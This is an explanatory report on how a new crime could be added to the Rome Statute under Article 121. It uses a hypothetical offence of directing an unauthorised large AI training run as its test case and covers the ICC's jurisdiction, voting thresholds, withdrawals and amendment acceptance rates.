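# Amending the Rome Statute to add a crime: Article 121 and the opt-in problem for an AI development crime

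## The International Criminal Court, its members and its crimes

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a permanent court in The Hague that tries people for the gravest international crimes. A diplomatic conference in Rome adopted it on 17 July 1998, by 120 votes to 7 with 21 abstentions, and it entered into force on 1 July 2002. States that have joined the treaty, which it calls States Parties, can amend it, including by adding a crime. Under Article 121(5), however, even an approved amendment to the Court's list of crimes takes effect only for the member states that accept it. Anyone who wants the Court to punish dangerous AI development would therefore have to get the crime into the treaty and then persuade the states that matter to accept it.

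Article 25 limits the Court's jurisdiction to "natural persons", which excludes states and companies, and Article 26 excludes anyone who was under 18 at the time of the alleged crime. If an AI company broke an international rule, the defendant would be its chief executive or whoever else took the decision. High office is no defence, even for a serving head of state (Article 27). A conviction can bring up to 30 years in prison, or life in extreme cases, along with fines and forfeiture of the proceeds, but the judges cannot dissolve a firm or close a data centre. The Court is meant as a last resort and takes a case only where the national courts with jurisdiction are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely.

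Member states run the court through the Assembly of States Parties (the Assembly), where each has one vote. The Assembly elects the judges, sets the budget and adopts amendments. Its twenty-fifth session is scheduled for 30 November to 7 December 2026 in The Hague (Assembly of States Parties, 2026).

### The four crimes in Article 5

Article 5 lists the crimes within the Court's jurisdiction, and the articles after it define them. There are four, and the Assembly of States Parties (2025) named the same four in a resolution of December 2025:

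- Genocide (Article 6): killing, or one of a few other acts, with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part.
- Crimes against humanity (Article 7): murder, enslavement, torture and similar acts as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.
- War crimes (Article 8): serious violations of the laws of armed conflict, such as deliberate attacks on civilians.
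- Aggression (Article 8 *bis*): a leader's planning or waging of an armed attack by one state on another in manifest violation of the UN Charter.

None of them covers building a dangerous technology as such. The closest provisions, those on forbidden weapons in Article 8, punish only use. Since 2010, member states have added biological weapons and blinding lasers, among others, to the list of weapons whose use is a war crime. For the states that have accepted those additions, a commander who turns a blinding laser on enemy troops commits a war crime. The engineer who designed the laser and the company director who stockpiled it commit no crime under the Rome Statute by those acts alone.

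A developer could still be liable as an accomplice. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists one of the four crimes, or an attempt at one, for the purpose of facilitating it, including by providing the means. A company director who supplied an AI targeting system to help a militia massacre villagers could therefore be liable, but only if the militia carried out or attempted the massacre. Someone who trains a very dangerous system and keeps it on a server has not assisted any crime. The judges cannot extend an existing crime to cover that conduct, because Article 22 requires them to read definitions strictly, forbids extension by analogy and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. Covering it would require an amendment, which would apply only to future conduct, since Article 24 rules out liability for conduct from before the law was in force.

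### Whom the Court can reach

Articles 12 and 13 determine whether the Court can act. Article 13 sets out how a matter reaches the Court, and Article 12 sets out the link it must have to a consenting state.

Under Article 13, an investigation can begin in three ways. A member state or the UN Security Council can refer a "situation", meaning a conflict or series of events rather than a named suspect, to the Court's prosecutor. The prosecutor can also open an investigation on their own initiative if a panel of three judges authorises it.

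When a member state refers a matter or the prosecutor initiates it, Article 12(2) requires either that the conduct took place on the territory of a member state (including ships and aircraft registered there) or that the accused is a national of one. Because the United Kingdom is a member, the Court has jurisdiction over a British citizen who commits a war crime in a non-member country, and over a foreigner of any nationality who commits one in Britain.

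That second route can reach people whose own governments have never accepted the Court. In November 2024 the Court issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, and the United States responded with sanctions (Amnesty International, 2025). Israel is not a member, but Palestine has been one since 2015, and the judges based their jurisdiction on the alleged crimes having taken place in Gaza. Israel disputes that Palestine can confer this jurisdiction, but the underlying rule is not contested in the same way. If the alleged crimes took place on a member's territory, the suspect's nationality does not matter.

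A state that has not joined the Court can also give it jurisdiction, by lodging a declaration under Article 12(3) that accepts the Court's jurisdiction over particular crimes. Ukraine lodged declarations in 2014 and 2015, and became a member only on 1 January 2025. According to Meduza's *On day of Putin’s visit, Tajikistan notifies UN of withdrawal* (2026), the Court issued its warrant for the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in 2023, on suspicion of unlawful deportation. Neither Russia nor Ukraine was a member then, and the Court had jurisdiction because Ukraine had accepted it by declaration.

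The UN Security Council, acting under its powers to maintain peace and security, can refer a situation in any country to the Court, even if the alleged crimes were not committed on a member's territory or by a member's nationals. It referred the situations in Darfur, Sudan, in 2005 and in Libya in 2011, although neither state had joined the Court. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a referral.

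These ordinary rules apply in full to genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Aggression has its own, narrower rules. A new crime would also have narrower rules, because the second sentence of Article 121(5) (the exclusion clause) bars the Court from trying it when it is committed by a national of a member that has not accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory.

Even where the Court has jurisdiction, it has no police and relies on states to arrest suspects and hand them over. In *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*, the Court's president, Tomoko Akane (2026), counted 32 publicly known arrest warrants that states had not carried out by the end of the latest reporting period. Tajikistan, a member state, did not arrest Vladimir Putin on the Court's warrant when he visited in 2025.

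### Members, non-members and withdrawals

As of December 2026, the Court has 125 member states. Akane gave that number to the UN General Assembly on 2 November, and The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) gave the same figure three weeks later. The members include nearly all of Europe, every country in South America and roughly half of Africa, as well as Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia.

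The most powerful non-member states are the United States, China, Russia and India. The United States, Russia and Israel signed the treaty but later told the United Nations that they would not join. China and India never signed. The absence of the United States and China matters most for an AI crime, because American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest AI models.

Seven of the Court's 125 members are leaving. A member withdraws by notifying the UN Secretary-General in writing, and under Article 127(1) the withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice is received, or later if the notice says so. Only formal notice begins this period. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their withdrawal in 2025, denouncing the Court as an instrument of "neocolonial repression", but did not file notice until June 2026.

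| State | Date of notice | Withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Mali | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Venezuela | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2027 |
| Chad | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 |
| Naoero (formerly Nauru) | 23 September 2026 | 23 September 2027 |
| Tajikistan | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2027 |

The date for Tajikistan comes from the United Nations' *C.N.506.2026.TREATIES-XVIII.10 (Depositary Notification)* (2026), the formal notice to the other parties. The last four states on the list filed after the United States began a diplomatic campaign against the Court in July 2026. If all seven withdraw and no state joins, membership will fall to 118 by late November 2027. Each state remains a member, with a vote on any amendment, until its withdrawal takes effect. After that, the rules for non-member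 states apply to it.

Some of the withdrawing states may still stay. Hungary gave notice on 2 June 2025, but the Assembly asked it to reconsider, and it revoked the notice on 29 May 2026, four days before it would have left. The Gambia and South Africa also revoked their notices in 2017. In August 2026, the Assembly also asked Chad and Venezuela to bring their grievances to it instead of leaving, according to ICTJ's *ICC Body Urges Chad and Venezuela to Reverse Course on Withdrawal* (2026).

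So far only Burundi, in 2017, and the Philippines, in 2019, have completed a withdrawal. The Court can still try people for crimes committed while a state was a member. Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, faces three counts of crimes against humanity over killings that the prosecution dates to his country's years as a member. The Court set his trial to open on 30 November 2026, more than seven years after the Philippines left.

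### The test case: a crime of AI development

In the rest of this report, "the AI development crime" means knowingly directing a training run above an internationally agreed size without authorisation. This is a deliberately simple illustration, used to show how the amendment rules would affect an AI crime, and a real draft would need far more detail.

A training run is the long computation that turns data into a working AI model. Its size is usually given as the total number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties for the developer, but not a prison sentence. The test case assumes that states have agreed on a worldwide limit, with some body able to license runs above it, although no such agreement exists.

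Given such an agreement, a prosecutor would have to prove that the accused directed the run, that it exceeded the limit, that nobody with the power to authorise it had done so, and that the accused knew all of this. The head of a laboratory who orders a run after the licensing body has refused permission would be guilty, but an engineer on the same project who honestly believes that the licence was granted would not. The prosecutor would not have to show that the model harmed, or could have harmed, anyone.

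That last feature makes the crime easier to prove, but it is also the obvious objection to the crime. Article 5 reserves the Court for "the most serious crimes", those that matter to every country, and the present four all involve violence, persecution or armed force. A run over the limit might produce a harmless model. Supporters would have to argue that the danger of the largest systems justifies punishing the breach itself, before anyone can tell how a given run will turn out. Size is also a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from smaller runs. States would therefore have to keep revising the limit.

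No state had proposed an AI development crime by the end of 2024. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) lists pending proposals from seven states, none of which concern AI. Sierra Leone, for instance, wanted to add the slave trade to the crimes against humanity and the war crimes, while Belgium and Mexico had proposed amendments to the article on war crimes. The list is two years old, so a state may have proposed an AI crime since.

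Vanuatu's proposal to add ecocide to Article 5 as a fifth crime is the closest parallel to the test case. It defines ecocide as an unlawful or wanton act by someone who knows the act is substantially likely to cause severe environmental harm that is either widespread or long-lasting. Under the draft, an act is "unlawful" if it breaks applicable national or international law, so the crime would depend partly on rules outside the Rome Statute, much as the AI development crime would take its size limit from a separate agreement. Unlike the AI development crime, ecocide requires an act that is at least likely to do grave damage. *Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026) noted that ecocide was still only a proposal as of November 2026.

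## How a new crime is proposed and adopted

Article 121(1) to (3) sets out how member states turn a draft crime into an agreed text. A member state submits a draft to the UN Secretary-General, who sends it to the other members. The Assembly decides whether to take it up, and the members then adopt it by consensus or, if they cannot agree, by a two-thirds vote. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. In practice the process can be slow, because a working group discusses proposals first, and some have been with the group since 2009.

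### Submitting a text

"Any State Party" may propose an amendment under Article 121(1), as reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *Final Clauses*. The proposer needs no co-sponsor, and Vanuatu, with roughly 300,000 people, has the same right as Germany. The United States and China are not members, so they would have to persuade a member to propose an AI crime for them.

Companies and campaign groups cannot submit a text either, but they can write one. In 2020 the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign organisation, convened an expert panel, which published a definition of ecocide in June 2021, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Rome Statute of the International Crime Court*. The draft that Vanuatu submitted three years later follows that definition almost word for word. An AI safety organisation could also draft a definition and then look for a government to sponsor it.

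The Secretary-General is the treaty's depositary, the official who keeps the original and handles formal notices, and cannot reject a proposal on its merits. Five states submitted an amendment on the crime of aggression on 4 April 2025, and the Secretary-General sent the text to the other members in six languages three days later, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025).

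### Taking it up

Under Article 121(2), the Assembly must wait at least three months from the date of that notice. At its next meeting, it decides whether to take up the proposal, by a simple majority of the states "present and voting". Abstentions do not count, so if 90 states attended and 40 abstained, 26 votes would be enough. The meeting can be the regular annual session or a special one. The special session on aggression opened on 7 July 2025, exactly three months after the Secretary-General's notice.

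The Assembly can then deal with the text itself or convene a Review Conference, a separate meeting of member states to consider amendments. Article 123 required the Secretary-General to call the first one seven years after the Rome Statute entered into force, and states held it in Kampala, Uganda, from 31 May to 11 June 2010. Article 123(2) also lets any member state request a conference, which goes ahead if a majority of all member states, currently 63, approves.

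A Review Conference and the Assembly adopt amendments under the same voting rule, so the main advantage of a conference is time. The Assembly of States Parties (2025) limited its regular sessions to six working days, with up to three more in years when it elects judges, and those days must also cover the budget and the Court's other business. Sponsors of an AI crime would have several technical terms to define, so they might well prefer the longer meeting.

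### Adoption by consensus or by 84 votes

Under Article 121(3), members need to vote only if they cannot reach consensus, meaning agreement without a formal objection from any state. A state can criticise an amendment and still let it through, as Japan did with the draft on aggression at Kampala. The members have adopted every amendment so far by consensus, including the additions to the list of forbidden weapons.

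If even one state objects, adoption requires "a two-thirds majority of States Parties". Two thirds of 125 is 83.3, so the sponsors would need 84 votes. Some published counts are one too low, including the figure of 83 that the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gave in Opinio Juris' *States Seek to Harmonize ICC Jurisdiction Regarding Aggression*.

The fraction applies to all member states, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If 100 states attended, 83 voted in favour and 17 abstained, the amendment would fail. On most other matters of substance, the Assembly needs only two thirds of those present and voting (Article 112(7)), so the same 83 votes would be enough. A member that owes two full years of contributions normally loses its vote (Article 112(8)), but on the plain wording of Article 121(3) it still counts as one of the 125 members.

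The target will fall if the seven pending withdrawals take effect:

| Situation | Members | Two thirds | Votes needed | Votes the sponsors can do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 125 | 83.3 | 84 | 41 |
| After Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali leave (24 June 2027) | 122 | 81.3 | 82 | 40 |
| After all seven leave (20 November 2027) | 118 | 78.7 | 79 | 39 |

Adoption does not necessarily become easier when members leave and fewer votes are needed. If three members leave, the number of votes needed falls by about two, so the sponsors are worse off if all three would have voted yes.

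### The Working Group on Amendments

Most of the discussion takes place in the Working Group on Amendments, which Article 121 does not mention. The Assembly of States Parties set up the group in 2009 to examine proposals and identify those the Assembly could adopt. The group cannot adopt amendments itself. Before the 2025 special session, its chair described its role as "strictly preparatory", according to the group's report to that session.

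In 2024 the group met only twice, on 9 September and 6 November. According to the Assembly of States Parties, sponsors could give updates on their proposals at each meeting, and all delegations could comment. Trinidad and Tobago, South Africa and Kenya declined to present their proposals at either meeting, but the proposals stayed on the list.

The group seeks consensus and has no deadline for reaching it. A sponsor that doubts it has 84 votes will usually prefer more discussion to a defeat, and opponents have little reason to force a vote on a proposal that isn't advancing. A proposal can therefore stay pending for years. Belgium, Mexico and Sierra Leone each had an item in the group's report for 2021 (Assembly of States Parties), and all three still had one in 2024. Some proposals on the 2024 list date from the group's creation, including one from Trinidad and Tobago that would add international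 drug trafficking to the Rome Statute as a crime.

Other proposals have succeeded. Belgium's 2009 proposals on weapons led to the 2017 amendments on biological weapons and blinding lasers. The Assembly acted faster on Switzerland's 2018 proposal to make the deliberate starvation of civilians a war crime in civil wars, adopting the amendment in December 2019. Both proposals extended the existing article on war crimes and built on rules that many states had already accepted. Starving civilians, for instance, was already a war crime in wars between states. An AI development crime would have no comparable rule to extend.

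### Ecocide and slavery

The ecocide proposal is the most prominent current attempt to add a fifth crime. Vanuatu called for such a crime at the Assembly in December 2019. Almost five years later, on 9 September 2024, it submitted a text with Fiji and Samoa and introduced the proposal in the Working Group. By the group's second meeting, in November, Vanuatu had added draft Elements of Crimes, which set out what a prosecutor must prove. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared its support on 31 October 2024.

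It is unclear whether the three-month period in Article 121(2) has begun for the ecocide proposal. Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly*, wrote that the three states had introduced the crime to both the UN Secretary-General and the Working Group. According to the group's 2024 report, however, the Assembly's secretariat circulated the proposal, and the only pending proposals listed as coming from the Secretary-General, as depositary, date from 2014 and 2017. The period runs from the Secretary-General's notice, so the Working Group can fully discuss a text before the formal procedure has started.

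Jojo Mehta, who heads Stop Ecocide International, said in The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* that the ecocide initiative had "progressed at rocket speed", because hardly anyone had heard the term "ecocide" a few years earlier. That fairly describes the public campaign. In the Assembly, the proposal has gained sponsors and a detailed text, but the members have not adopted it.

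Sierra Leone's slavery proposal is narrower, because it would expand Articles 7 and 8 without adding a fifth crime to Article 5. The Assembly's secretariat circulated the text in May 2023 and again in September 2024. At the Working Group's last meeting of 2024, Sierra Leone was still inviting other delegations to share their concerns.

Both proposals remained pending as of 5 December 2026. In its December 2025 resolution, the Assembly of States Parties invited the group to continue considering "all amendment proposals" and to report to the twenty-fifth session, now under way in The Hague. The timetable in the Trust Fund for Victims' *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) schedules the closing resolutions for 7 December. The programme also included a side event on environmental harm on 3 December, co-hosted by Vanuatu, but side events cannot adopt amendments.

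### The 2025 special session on aggression

The attempt to widen the Court's jurisdiction over aggression got further. States had already listed the crime in the treaty in 1998, agreed its definition at Kampala in 2010 and allowed the Court to try it from July 2018, but under much narrower rules than the other three crimes. Unless the Security Council refers the situation, the Court cannot try aggression committed by a non-member's nationals or on a non-member's territory, and a member state can opt out. By July 2025, the Court had not opened any investigations into aggression.

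In November 2024, Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu, one state from each of the UN's five regional groups, circulated a paper proposing to give the Court the same jurisdiction over aggression as it has over the other crimes. They asked for monthly meetings, and the Working Group held six between January and July 2025. The sponsors and their declared supporters, called the "Group of Friends", numbered 37. That was an unusually strong start for an amendment, but they would need 84 votes if any state objected.

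On 5 June, Liechtenstein submitted a draft resolution to adopt the amendment. On 27 June, ten days before the session, Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom responded with a draft to postpone the decision. Their first version would have called a Review Conference only after two thirds of the member states had ratified the Kampala amendments on aggression. Only 48 states had done so by then, so this condition alone could have caused a delay of many years. A later version proposed another special session within seven years, even without those ratifications.

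The opponents argued that states needed more time and that the special session was the wrong place to settle such a serious question. Some also worried about having to change their national criminal law. In the Working Group, some states had defended the narrow rules as part of a hard-won compromise at Kampala. States also disagreed about which paragraph of Article 121 would govern the amendment's entry into force. Supporters replied that victims of aggression deserved the same access to justice as victims of genocide, and that delay could make the different rules permanent.

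The session met in New York from 7 to 9 July. According to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap*, a majority of the states in the informal negotiations favoured Liechtenstein's draft and a minority preferred the rival text. This does not show that the sponsors would have won a vote, because the coalition campaigned for the amendment and a majority of those taking part could still have been well short of the 84 needed. The United States, which as an observer could speak but not vote, threatened action against the Court unless it dropped its investigations and arrest warrants against Americans and Israelis.

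On the last day of the special session, the members adopted a compromise by consensus. It committed the Assembly of States Parties to "the aim of strengthening" the Court's jurisdiction over aggression but left the amendment for later, and neither side put the amendment to a vote. The Assembly will take stock at a two-day meeting in 2027 and hold another special session in 2029, both in New York. The Assembly had recorded repeated warnings in the Working Group that open division could damage the Court's credibility, which helps explain why a sizeable group of supporters accepted a four-year delay.

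The compromise also created a subgroup of the Working Group to continue the discussions. On 23 April 2026, the subgroup heard two legal experts, Claus Kress on the definition of aggression and the conditions for jurisdiction, and Jennifer Trahan on the respective roles of the Court and the Security Council, according to the Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression (GIPA, 2026). As of December 2026, the amendment is still pending, and the next scheduled opportunity for a decision is the 2029 session.

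### Taking an AI crime through the procedure

Finding a sponsor would be the easiest part, because a single small member state could start the process. A group of sponsors from several regions would have a better chance of attracting votes. The aggression amendment had such a group, a definition that states had accepted 15 years earlier and a session devoted to the subject, but states still did not adopt it.

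An AI proposal would first have to define what counts as one training run, how to measure its size and who can authorise it. If the Rome Statute contained the size limit, every change to the limit would need another amendment, adopted by consensus or 84 votes. The test case avoids this by leaving the number to a separate agreement, but some states would object to a crime whose scope a different body could widen after they had accepted it.

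Adopting the crime by consensus would require that no member with an AI industry object. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, four of the five states behind the rival draft in 2025, have AI developers. Any one of them could block consensus, though their position on aggression does not show how they would treat an AI crime. If any member objected, the sponsors would need 84 governments to vote yes, including many with no AI developers to regulate and little reason to take a position.

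The earliest realistic opportunity for adoption is the Assembly's twenty-sixth session, planned for The Hague. If the session is held at the usual time, in November or December 2027, the Secretary-General would have to circulate the text by about August. An AI proposal would also compete for members' time. The United States imposed sanctions on the Court as an institution on 9 October 2026, as Akane told the UN General Assembly. Concerns about US sanctions and visa restrictions led the Assembly to move its 2026 session out of New York, which also shortened the session from 11 days to 8, as Jimenez Martinez (2026) noted in *Governing Under Siege*.

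Some members may be preparing amendments to narrow the Court's jurisdiction. In Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Kersten saw growing signs that members would change the Rome Statute to meet the demands of US President Donald Trump. Such an amendment would face the same adoption rule as a new crime, so 42 members could stop it by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

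## Article 121(4) and Article 121(5): two ways an amendment takes effect

An adopted amendment has no legal effect until states accept it. To accept, a government deposits an instrument of ratification or acceptance (the two have the same legal effect) with the UN Secretary-General. This can take much longer than voting for the amendment, because many governments need their parliament's approval before they can deposit the instrument, and some must first change their criminal code.

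Article 121 has two rules for how an amendment takes effect. Under paragraph 4, an amendment takes effect only after seven eighths of the members have accepted it, and it then binds all of them. Under paragraph 5, which covers amendments to the crimes, it binds only the states that accept it. Members have adopted seven amendments since 2010, counting the three from 2017 separately, and the most widely accepted one has been accepted by 40% of members.

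### The two rules side by side

Under paragraph 4, the general rule, an amendment enters into force "for all States Parties" one year after "seven-eighths of them" have deposited their instruments (current text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Art. 121 Amendments*). With 125 States Parties, that requires 110 acceptances. The first sentence of paragraph 5, the opt-in rule, makes an exception for amendments to "articles 5, 6, 7 and 8", which list and define the crimes. These amendments enter into force only "for those States Parties which have accepted the amendment", one year after each state's own deposit.

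| | Article 121(4) | Article 121(5) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Most of the treaty outside Articles 5 to 8 | Articles 5, 6, 7 and 8 |
| Acceptances needed | Seven eighths of the members, now 110 of 125 | One |
| When the amendment takes effect | For all members on the same day, one year after the 110th acceptance | State by state, one year after each acceptance |
| Whom it binds | Every member, including those that refused | Accepting states |
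| What a state that refuses can do | Leave the treaty with immediate effect, under Article 121(6) | Stay a member on the old terms |

Suppose the Assembly adopted two amendments on 1 December 2027, one under each paragraph, and Germany accepted both on 1 June 2028. The amendment under paragraph 5 would bind Germany from 1 June 2029, whatever other states did. The amendment under paragraph 4 would not take effect for any member until 109 more states had accepted it and another year had passed. If the 110th state accepted it on 1 March 2045, it would take effect on 1 March 2046 for every member, including up to 15 that had never accepted it.

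Those 15 could leave without the usual year's notice. Article 121(6) gives them this right from the time seven eighths of the member states have accepted the amendment until one year after it enters into force. In the example, that period would run from 1 March 2045 to 1 March 2047. A state that left in the first year would be out before the amendment applied to it. Article 127(2) would still require it to pay any contributions it owed and cooperate with investigations that began while it was a member. No state has been able to use this right, because no amendment has been accepted by seven eighths of the members.

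A state that refuses an amendment under paragraph 5 does not need to withdraw from the Statute. It keeps its seat and vote in the Assembly of States Parties, and the exclusion clause bars the Court from exercising jurisdiction over the new crime when it is committed by that state's nationals or on its territory.

Under paragraph 4, a state that does nothing has the same effect as one that refuses. Sixteen members can hold up an amendment indefinitely by not accepting it, even if all of them voted for it in the Assembly. The pending withdrawals would change the numbers only slightly. Paragraph 4 does not fix a date for counting the members, but if the count follows current membership, an amendment would need 104 acceptances in an Assembly of 118, and 15 members could block it.

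The choice between the two rules is therefore largely between equal treatment under paragraph 4 and an early start under paragraph 5. Manson (2010), in *Identifying the Rough Edges of the Kampala Compromise*, described the drawback of paragraph 4 as a delay "possibly of decades" and the drawback of paragraph 5 as a "two-tier" jurisdiction, in which the Court can try the leaders of some members but not others. Before the Kampala conference of 2010, many states were prepared to wait and wanted paragraph 4 to govern most of the aggression amendments, because they thought it wrong for the Court to be able to try one member's leaders for starting a war but not another's.

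The conference still chose paragraph 5. According to Cambodia Tribunal Monitor (2010), the decisive draft came from Christian Wenaweser, then the Assembly's president, on the morning of 10 June. It put the whole package under paragraph 5, so the seven-eighths requirement did not apply.

A few amendments need no acceptances. Article 122 lists provisions of an "exclusively institutional nature", such as those on how the judges choose their president, and changes to them bind every member six months after adoption. The list does not include the definitions of crimes.

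### The default rule of treaty law

The general rule in international law is that an amendment to a treaty does not bind an existing party that does not join the amendment. This rule is in Article 40(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. For example, if ten states have agreed to catch no more than 100 tonnes of fish each, and seven of them later agree to lower the limit to 80, the other three may still catch 100. The old limit also still applies between any of the seven and any of the three, under Article 30(4)(b).

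This rule is only a default, and Article 40(1) lets states write a different one into their own treaty. Article 121(4) does so: once 110 members have accepted an amendment, it binds the rest without their consent. Article 108 of the UN Charter is similar but has a lower threshold. An amendment binds every UN member once two thirds of them have ratified it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council.

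Both rules preserve, at least in part, the principle that states are bound only by what they agree to. A government that joins the Rome Statute accepts paragraph 4, and so agrees in advance that a large enough majority can change its obligations. Paragraph 6 lets a government that regrets this withdraw, but it has to leave the whole treaty even if it objects to only one amendment.

Under the opt-in rule, a member that does not accept a new crime has the same obligations as before, which is also the default under Article 40(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The exclusion clause in Article 121(5) goes further, because it also restricts what the Court may do based on other states' consent.

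### Why states wanted a veto in 1998

At Rome, each state secured a veto over whether new crimes would apply to it, but no state can stop the others from adopting a crime and being bound by it. This arrangement exists mostly because of what states gave up elsewhere in the treaty.

A 1994 draft by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, would have let each member accept the Court's jurisdiction crime by crime, except for genocide, where jurisdiction was automatic. But under Article 12(1) of the final treaty, a state that joins accepts jurisdiction over every crime in Article 5. Article 120 also forbids reservations, the statements with which states exempt themselves from parts of a treaty. A government deciding whether to join in 1998 could read the list of crimes, but it had to accept all of them or stay out. That decision would have been much harder if 110 other states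 could later add crimes without that government's consent.

States had reason to expect attempts to lengthen the Statute's list of crimes. The Rome conference had left out terrorism and drug trafficking for lack of agreement and recommended that a later Review Conference consider both. India had tried to add nuclear weapons to the list of forbidden weapons. France and the United Kingdom, which have nuclear weapons and later joined the Court, had an obvious interest in preventing a majority from later imposing that ban on them.

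Aggression raised the same difficulty more sharply, because the treaty listed the crime without defining it. As Manson argued, a state that joined before 2010 could not have known the terms on which the Court would eventually try the crime. The state could reasonably have assumed that, if those terms took effect under paragraph 5, the Court would apply them to it only after it had accepted them.

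Article 124 reflects similar caution about crimes already on the list. It lets a joining state exclude war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory from the Court's jurisdiction for seven years. France had pressed for such a concession and used the clause when it ratified.

Accounts by people who took part in or followed the negotiations support this reading only loosely. Manson only suspected that many participants wanted to stay close to Article 40(4) of the Vienna Convention. David Scheffer, who led the US delegation, told Congress after the conference that it had produced "reasonable amendment procedures", although he opposed the treaty on other grounds. His approval fits the idea that even governments wary of the Court were content with the protection these procedures gave them, but the phrase is too general to show which paragraph he meant.

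The drafters do not seem to have worked out how the opt-in rule would work in detail. A participant in the Rome negotiations, writing for Cambodia Tribunal Monitor from Kampala, did not recall anyone thinking through what would have to change elsewhere in the treaty each time states added a crime. An early version of the text, which the University of Minnesota reproduces, applied the opt-in rule only to amendments to "article 5", which only lists the crimes. The current version also covers amendments to Articles 6, 7 and 8, which contain definitions. A member can therefore decide whether a wider definition of war crimes applies to it, as well as whether a new crime does.

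### Acceptances since 2010

The UN Treaty Collection, the UN's official register of treaties, records every deposit. The table below shows the position on 5 December 2026. Its totals combine the July 2026 figures in the Assembly of States Parties' *Rome Statute and other agreements* with later deposits by Ireland, which accepted six amendments on 23 September, and Finland, which accepted four on 1 December.

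| Amendment | Adopted | Rule | Acceptances | Share of 125 members | Years since adoption | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison, gas and expanding bullets in civil wars | June 2010 | 121(5) | 50 | 40% | 16.5 | 3.0 |
| Aggression | June 2010 | 121(5) | 49 | 39% | 16.5 | 3.0 |
| Deletion of Article 124 | November 2015 | 121(4) | 29 | 23% | 11.0 | 2.6 |
| Biological weapons | December 2017 | 121(5) | 30 | 24% | 9.0 | 3.3 |
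| Weapons with fragments invisible to X-rays | December 2017 | 121(5) | 28 | 22% | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Blinding lasers | December 2017 | 121(5) | 28 | 22% | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Starvation of civilians in civil wars | December 2019 | 121(5) | 26 | 21% | 7.0 | 3.7 |

Although the rates are similar, all six amendments under the opt-in rule are in force for at least one state, while the seventh amendment, which deletes Article 124, is in force for none.

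That deletion should have been easy to accept, because it removes a transitional clause that only new members can invoke and creates no new crime for parliaments to write into national law. But UN Treaty Collection's *Amendment to article 124 of the Rome Statute* listed only 27 acceptances by November 2025, ten years after adoption. Poland and Ireland have since accepted it, leaving it 81 short of the 110 it needs. At the average rate so far, the last of these would come in about 2057. If the seven departing states leave, the target falls to 104. None of the seven had accepted the deletion, so the count would stay the same and the target would be reached only about two years earlier.

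Meanwhile, the clause remains available. Ukraine invoked it when ratifying the Rome Statute in October 2024, almost nine years after the Assembly agreed to delete the clause. Ukraine did so to keep its own nationals outside the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years.

Under the opt-in rule, an amendment can take effect even if only one state has accepted it. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute*, the amendment on undetectable fragments took effect for Luxembourg on 2 April 2020, a year after the country deposited its acceptance. Luxembourg was the only state to which it applied for the next eleven weeks, until it took effect for Slovakia. The time from an amendment's adoption to its first legal effect has ranged from 22 months, for starvation, to 35 months, for aggression.

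States can add their own conditions to this. The aggression amendments took effect for Liechtenstein in May 2013, but their text barred the Court from trying the crime until a year had passed since the 30th acceptance and the Assembly had taken a further decision in 2017 or later. Palestine supplied the 30th acceptance in June 2016, six years after states adopted the amendments in Kampala. The biological weapons amendment received its 30th acceptance only this week, from Finland, so the same condition would still bar the Court from trying that crime.

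Acceptances have slowed over time, which the average rates don't show. Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 12 states accepting the 2010 war-crimes amendment in 2013 alone, but only one a year from 2018 to 2021. The amendment had 32 acceptances by the end of 2016 and has gained 18 in the ten years since. Acceptances of the aggression amendments have also slowed. An early 2022 version of the Assembly of States Parties' *Rome Statute and other agreements* listed 43, and the total was 46 in November 2024 and is 49 now. The governments most interested in an amendment tend to accept it in the first few years, leaving fewer willing states after that.

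States have recently been accepting the newer amendments faster. In November 2024 the Assembly of States Parties counted 22 acceptances of the amendment on biological weapons, 20 each of those on non-detectable fragments and blinding lasers, and 18 of the one on starvation. Each has gained eight since.

Governments often put several amendments through parliament together, so these are not four separate signs of enthusiasm. Many of the table's entries come from the same few decisions. Denmark accepted all seven amendments on 1 January 2025, and Seychelles did the same six months later. Poland and San Marino each accepted five in a single day.

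### Which states have accepted

Fifty-five members have accepted at least one amendment, and 70 have accepted none. Most acceptances have come from Europe. Of the 26 states that have accepted the starvation amendment, 23 are European, and the others are New Zealand, Seychelles and Uruguay. Only four of the 33 African members have accepted any amendment, and one of those, Niger, is leaving the Court.

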